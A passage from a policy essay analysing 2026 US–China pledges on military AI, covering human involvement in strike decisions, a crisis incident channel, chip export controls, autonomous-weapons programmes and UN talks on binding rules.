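The United States would break none of these promises if it used AI to find every Chinese missile and the president then ordered a strike on them. China would not break them either if an officer approved an AI-designed cyberattack on the American power grid. The promises mainly address a war that starts through a malfunction or a misunderstanding. Fearon's declining state fears what its rival will deliberately do with new power, and the rival can do all of it with a human in charge.

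Human involvement is still worth having. If each side's automated defences treated the other's reactions as new attacks, a small clash could grow within seconds, and a person who had to approve the next step might stop it. But in battle, a state would be tempted to break its promise to keep humans involved, because its drones may lose if they have to wait for approval and the enemy's don't.

A breach would also be hard to prove. The same drone can fly under an operator's control or choose its own targets, depending on its software. If it kept finding new targets while heavy jamming blocked its radio link, the enemy could reasonably conclude that nobody was controlling it. But the two countries would already be fighting by then, and a complaint about a broken promise would matter little.

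None of the announced terms includes a penalty, so a government that intended to break its word could have agreed to all of them.

### What a crisis channel can do

The incident channel could prevent some mistakes, depending on what the two governments send through it. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down part of the American grid during a dispute over Taiwan, and Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing ordered it. A denial from Beijing should not by itself change that estimate, since a guilty government would deny it too.

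Suppose Beijing can also send records that help engineers trace the attack. An innocent government could supply convincing records 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 20 per cent of the time. If Beijing sends convincing records, the chance that it was responsible falls to about 10 per cent, and if it doesn't, the chance rises to about 63 per cent.

The channel would therefore work much better if both sides agreed beforehand on what to send. They may be reluctant, because useful records could expose weaknesses in their own networks. In September, it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

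A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to cut off military contact to show displeasure, so the channel may close when it is most needed. The memorandum would be a real improvement if it obliged both sides to keep answering in a crisis. The caller would notice immediately if the other side broke that obligation.

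### Export controls as a signal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts the promise about human involvement with Washington's stronger ban on Chinese companies, and notes that neither government has explained how the promise would work.

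Bessent told CNBC that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on human involvement, and that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. His first point is fair for the narrow promise, since a country can restrict chip sales and still require an officer to approve an attack. But the controls are meant to preserve America's lead in computing power, which is a large part of why China would need an American promise of restraint.

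The chip export controls cost American chipmakers sales, which makes them a costly signal that Washington is determined to stay ahead. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do with its lead. An aggressive government would impose them to dominate China, but a restrained one might also impose them because it feared what China would do after catching up. China gets fewer chips either way, and its leaders can't tell from the controls alone which motive Washington has.

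American policy leaves some room for bargaining. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence, but Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to develop their own. They may be right not to depend on a supplier that could cut them off. Chinese commentators predicted tighter American controls and argued that these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026). The fewer American chips China uses, the less Washington can gain by offering to sell them or threatening to stop.

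China has also used export restrictions. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic products need. At the Washington summit the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. The short extension helps because each side can end its concessions soon after the other cheats. A deal that exchanged chip licences for limits on military AI could work in a similar way, and the trade negotiators who handle the AI dialogue would be well placed to discuss one. It would still fail if one country gained so much power between renewals that it no longer needed the deal.

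### Military programmes and the UN talks

Both armed forces are preparing to fight with more AI. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. A memo dated 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, sets a target for the command to begin operating by October 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

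China's military expects what it calls "intelligentised" war. In 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up developing unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In September 2025 China displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing.

Neither government has promised to build fewer autonomous weapons, so none of this breaks a promise. But it shows how vague the word "involved" is. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can mean approving each target or only deciding where and when to release a weapon. A government could therefore expand its autonomous forces for years and sincerely claim to be keeping the promise Bessent described.

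A treaty could settle what human involvement means. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

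The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. If it wanted to hold China to a promise about human involvement, it had an obvious opportunity to strengthen that promise, but its proposal would have delayed and weakened the promise instead. Washington may have had a defensible reason. If nobody can check whether a drone's software follows the rules, a binding treaty might restrain the countries that obey it and leave the others free to cheat.

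China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to do more than their makers expected. Few real weapons would qualify, and a ban on use would still allow China to develop and store those that did. The conference works by consensus, so neither government can have blocked the November decision, but that is weak evidence that either would accept binding limits. Earlier in 2026, both declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

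### Whether the talks can lead to more

The promises so far are easy to dismiss as empty talk. Trump said before the Washington summit that he wanted no change. After Shenzhen he said he had agreed to guardrails, but nobody had defined them. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, thinks the three-power declaration should probably be disregarded, and points out that its vow about nuclear war repeats one that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. The two governments may not even agree on what "strategic stability" means. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their statements from May and finds that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

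Reagan and Gorbachev's vow can also support a more hopeful view. It didn't require either leader to give anything up, yet two years later they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with inspections that would once have seemed impossible. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline less than two months before they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The vow and the hotline didn't produce these treaties by themselves. Negotiators had worked on both subjects for years, and by 1987 Gorbachev badly wanted to reduce military spending. But officials who already had working relationships could act quickly when their leaders wanted an agreement.

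Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees something similar in the September summit. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than a friendship between two leaders. That matters because Trump's successor will inherit the channels without the friendship. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the May summit, is less hopeful. It predicts that strategic competition will continue unchanged, but says further meetings could still help limit risks and test commitments.

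There are small signs of movement. In May the White House based the new relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September it had changed this to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xi used the same three words in Shenzhen. Trump expected no guardrails in September but accepted minimal ones in November. These are only changes of wording, and Trump could reverse his position as easily as he changed it.

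The hopeful view seems reasonable for accidents, because a working channel helps both countries and neither needs much trust to use it. But nothing either country has said so far binds it not to exploit a decisive lead. To reduce that danger, the channels would need to lead to commitments that limit what a government can do with its power, and negotiators have not publicly begun to discuss any.

Modest steps would be better evidence of progress than another declaration. The two armed forces could sign their memorandum, and officials could publish a list of incidents that each side must report. Beijing could state the promise about military decisions in its own words. Engineers from both countries could begin testing ways to check a data centre without seeing its secrets. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but AsiaOne reported tariffs and the trade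 truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.
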